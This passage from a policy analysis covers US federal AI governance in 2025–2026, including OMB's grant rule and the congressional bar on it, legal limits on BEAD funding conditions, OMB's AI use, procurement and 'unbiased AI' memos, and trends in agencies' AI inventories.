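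OMB hoped to have the rule in effect by 1 October. It received almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then barred OMB, in a stopgap spending law, from finalizing the rule or anything substantially similar through 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

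Unless Congress extends the bar, OMB can finish the rule after that date. The National Science Foundation has dropped the provisions of its draft grant guidance that rested solely on OMB's proposal. AIBS says other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their policies, and it wants Congress to make clear that the bar covers those agencies too. The bar probably does not stop an agency from adding an AI condition to a single program under the December 2025 order.

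### Would a funding condition survive in court?

California could lose about $440 million in leftover (non-deployment) BEAD funds if Commerce listed the state's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as onerous and NTIA refused to release the money. The act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The estimate subtracts the $1.42 billion construction grant from the state's total BEAD funding, which a California legislator put at $1.86 billion in 2025.

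California's best argument would be that Congress never authorized the condition. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and an agency can add only the conditions that a statute allows. The 2021 law that created BEAD contains nothing about state AI laws. It lets NTIA approve additional uses of the money that serve the program's goals, but that is different from deciding which states may have it. The law also entitled states to their full allocations, according to StateScoop. California could also cite the Senate's 99–1 vote, although a failed bill from 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2021.

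Even a condition with a basis in the statute has to satisfy limits that the Supreme Court has set for federal grants to states.

- **Clear notice.** A state must know the terms when it accepts the money. California joined BEAD well before December 2025, so it could call the condition a surprise. NTIA could answer that the state has not yet accepted the leftover funds. That answer would be stronger once Commerce had published its list.
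- **Relation to the grant's purpose.** In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because drunk driving makes highways less safe. The link here is thinner. Trump told Commerce to explain how conflicting state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. But it is difficult to see how an AI company's incident report would interfere with a telehealth program in a rural county.
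- **Coercion.** In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which could exceed 10 percent of a state's budget. California's annual budget is over $300 billion, so losing $440 million would hurt but would probably not count as coercion.

California would therefore have a good chance of winning, mainly because of the missing authority. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the order as a whole rests on "faulty legal theories". This view has some precedent. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Trump needed authorization from Congress to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Local governments have since challenged new conditions on housing and transportation grants in *King County v. Turner*, a case covered in Inside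 Government Contracts' *Grants and Cooperative Agreements*.

The administration would have a better case with competitive grants. Congress often gives agencies wide discretion to choose among applicants, and no state is entitled to win. In 2019 the same appeals court allowed the Justice Department to give extra points to applicants for police grants who agreed to help with immigration enforcement. By analogy, an agency could give a state extra points in a competition for AI projects if its laws allow the project. The agency would need to publish this factor in advance and explain why it matters for the grant.

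The Action Plan's version of the policy would therefore be easier to defend in court than the order's. An agency that follows the plan has to connect the state's law to the effectiveness of the award, and a court would look for a similar connection. Under the order, an agency could withhold a grant over an AI law that has no bearing on the funded project, but it would need a statute that allows this.

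## How did OMB spread AI through the federal government?

OMB had written most of its rules on how agencies use and buy AI by April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. Its main step after the plan was a December 2025 memo that turned the plan's call for models without ideological bias into contract terms. GSA did more of the visible work of getting AI tools to federal employees. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, roughly 69 percent more than in 2024. But the count grew faster in 2024, and part of the 2025 increase comes from changes in reporting.

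### The April 2025 memos

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it.

Although Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, OMB kept much of the Biden-era system: chief AI officers, yearly public inventories of AI uses, and extra safeguards for riskier uses. M-25-21 gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer, the same deadline as in the 2024 OMB memo it replaced, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The tone changed more than the requirements did. In a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the administration described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy".

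A chief AI officer has to both promote and oversee an agency's use of AI. The officer advises the agency's head, keeps the inventory, helps prepare the workforce and advises on AI spending. The officer also sets up the process for deciding which uses need safeguards, tracks those decisions and can waive the safeguards. At large agencies, the officer is vice-chair of an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary. An agency can give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer.

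OMB's purchasing memo applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. It does not cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. Agencies must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Agencies must also be able to test a system themselves, on data the vendor has not seen. Contracts must protect against "lock-in", where switching to another vendor becomes too expensive. OMB also tells agencies to buy American AI as far as they can.

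### Which uses need safeguards

OMB's memo M-25-21 replaced Biden's two categories of risky AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with one, "high-impact". Under Biden, an AI use needed safeguards if it could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). M-25-21 requires safeguards only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

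OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. A use that isn't on the list is also high-impact if it meets the definition.

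For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
- monitor the system for errors and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards or stop using the AI. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency should still apply the safeguards where practical. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. For example, an emergency agency might need a flood-mapping tool before it can finish testing it. The officer must report each waiver to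 OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "a principal basis", which an agency can read narrowly, as a hiring memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) shows. In August 2026 OPM told agencies that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyze hiring data is usually not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. OPM acknowledged that employment decisions are on OMB's list, but reasoned that the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the AI's logic and then adopts its work. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

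OPM's argument is plausible if an AI tool ranks 300 job applicants and an official reads every application and checks the reasons for each score. But if she reads only the top 20, the tool has in practice rejected the other 280 without independent review. Agencies will be tempted to work this way because it saves far more time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards.

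OMB's wording gives some support to both sides. In M-25-21 it wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", which OPM also accepts. The phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so AI could be one and an official's judgment another. But in M-25-22, issued the same day, OMB described high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which is a harder test to meet.

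### What happened to the adoption measures

OMB had set itself a deadline of 2 July 2025 to convene the Chief AI Officer Council, three weeks before the Action Plan called for formalizing it. The council is to coordinate agencies' use of AI and share templates and examples. It will expire in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

GSA came closest to building the procurement toolbox. In August 2025 it opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. The same month it announced a deal that gave agencies up to a year of Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency. GSA (2025) said the deal advanced the Action Plan and supported OMB's April memos. It made similar deals with OpenAI and Google. OMB had separately told GSA in M-25-22 to plan public buying guides and build an internal website where agencies could share contract language and negotiated prices.

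The cheap deals made it much easier for agencies to start using AI, but they also risked the lock-in that concerned OMB. A department that builds its daily work around one chatbot for a year has less bargaining power when the $1 price expires.

The plan called for a mandate on staff access to frontier language models, but none of OMB's three AI memos contains one. Many agencies provided access anyway. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. His figure does not measure how many employees used the chatbots or received training. OMB and GSA offered a yearly AI training program before the plan, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to use it.

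There is less to report on the other three measures:

- **Talent exchange.** Searches turned up no program for lending AI specialists between agencies. The administration did create the U.S. Tech Force, which brings people into government for two years, but that is a hiring program. Brookings found only 160 federal job listings for full-time roles explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report.
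- **Capability sharing.** The plan wanted GSA to run a program for transferring AI tools between agencies. Searches turned up no launch of it. Under M-25-21, agencies already had to share custom AI code and models with one another, with exceptions for security, privacy and contracts.
- **Public-service agencies.** OMB was to convene the High Impact Service Providers, such as the tax and Social Security agencies. (The label is separate from high-impact AI.) Searches turned up no such meeting. Some of these agencies are adopting AI regardless. The Social Security Administration reported 17 uses for delivering services and processing benefits in 2025.

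### Access to Anthropic's models

OMB was cautious about Anthropic's Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Agencies could use it to find weaknesses in their own networks, but attackers could use it too. In April 2026, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, wrote in an email that officials wanted safeguards in place before "potentially releasing a modified version" to agencies. An OMB spokesperson then said that OMB had no policy process on the subject and was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026).

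A dispute between Anthropic and the administration complicated the decision. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous lethal weapons or surveillance of Americans. Trump then ordered agencies to remove Anthropic's tools within six months, less than a year after GSA offered them for $1. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June the White House had suffered a setback in its attempt to ban Anthropic's products but still had not given agencies clear guidance on Mythos.

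Access went ahead unevenly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the government's civilian cyberdefense agency, got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, before the White House had set clear terms for using it. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had cleared the way for users to regain access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No public OMB decision on agencies' access turned up for April to early July.

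### How "ideological bias" became a contract term

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the day the Action Plan appeared. To carry it out, Vought issued OMB memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. The memo covers every large language model an agency buys, except for national security systems. Agencies that use free open-source models don't have to apply the memo's contract terms but should check the models themselves.

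The order contains two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be nonpartisan. Its developer should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An employee could therefore still ask for a speech that argues one side.

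Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this, so they can easily meet the minimum. When the planned use calls for it, agencies may also ask for details such as the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, its content filters, and the results of the vendor's bias tests.

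Under the memo, agencies may ask whether a vendor changed its model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. Those would include European rules and state laws like Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump had criticized that same day in his order on state AI laws. OMB does not treat such a change as a violation, but the answer would show an agency where to look for one.

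New solicitations immediately had to include terms on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. Where practicable, they should add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies should also make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps them end a contract for default if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

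One objection is that neutrality can't be measured well enough to enforce. A common test gives a model paired prompts, such as requests to argue for stricter gun laws and then for looser ones, and compares the answers. This can catch a model that helps one side and refuses the other. It works less well on factual questions, where the evidence may favor one party's position and a truthful answer can look partisan. The two principles, truthfulness and neutrality, can therefore conflict, and an official has to decide which answer counts as biased.

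A second objection is that this discretion could let officials use contracts to police speech. The government can generally choose what it buys, but a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers, so agency pressure could change the answers everyone else gets.

OMB's memo does not directly answer either objection. It sets no passing score for neutrality and relies mainly on documents from vendors. OMB reduces the risk of abuse by applying the memo only to government purchases, telling agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and reserving termination for vendors that refuse to correct a problem. But these limits don't give a vendor an objective standard to cite if an official calls its model "woke".

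Hickok (2026) makes the opposite criticism, arguing that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Both criticisms can be right, because an agency could accept one vendor's paperwork without checking it and still single out another over a politically embarrassing answer.

### What the inventory shows

The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in spring 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings found that this was 69 percent more than in 2024, when the inventory ultimately contained 2,133 uses, as FedScoop reported. GovExec put the growth at 105 percent because it used a 2024 count of 1,757.

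| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses in the stricter risk category | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |
| NASA's reported uses | 18 | 425 |

NASA told FedScoop that its jump came from reporting research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51 percent. The true amount of AI use is hard to judge from the inventory for other reasons too. Nearly 60 percent of the listed uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet deployed, and about 9 percent of all listed uses had ended. But the inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies also report off-the-shelf commercial AI in a consolidated form, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), so a chatbot used daily by thousands of employees may count for less than a small research project.

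The growth is also hard to attribute to the Action Plan, because the total had already roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282 at 11 agencies over the same period. Better and cheaper models would probably have increased adoption in 2025 under any policy. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts and some alignment with the plan, but agencies could have bought the same tools without it. The administration most plausibly sped up adoption through GSA's $1 deals. None of these figures measures whether people got benefits faster or agencies made fewer mistakes.

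### Are agencies following the safeguards?

The share of uses in the stricter risk category fell partly because of how agencies applied the new test. Agencies decided that 110 uses in OMB's presumed categories were not high-impact. Counting those uses would have brought the share to about 15 percent, close to the 2024 figure. Brookings also matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the stricter category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Agencies moved another eight uses into the category.

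Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She suggested asking whether it is part of the decision at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would cover many minor uses, such as a tool that sorts documents before a caseworker reads them. As a narrower fix, OMB could publish examples of how much human review is enough.

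Agencies have also been slow to document the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information on managing risk. Without it, outsiders can't check whether those systems are safe, though agencies may have tested some of them without recording it. Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies added details to their inventories. Some also removed the high-impact label from particular uses, which removes the duty to apply the safeguards to them.

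An audit of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found more basic gaps. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general said it needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB had told large agencies, including the SBA, to have a governance board by July 2025.
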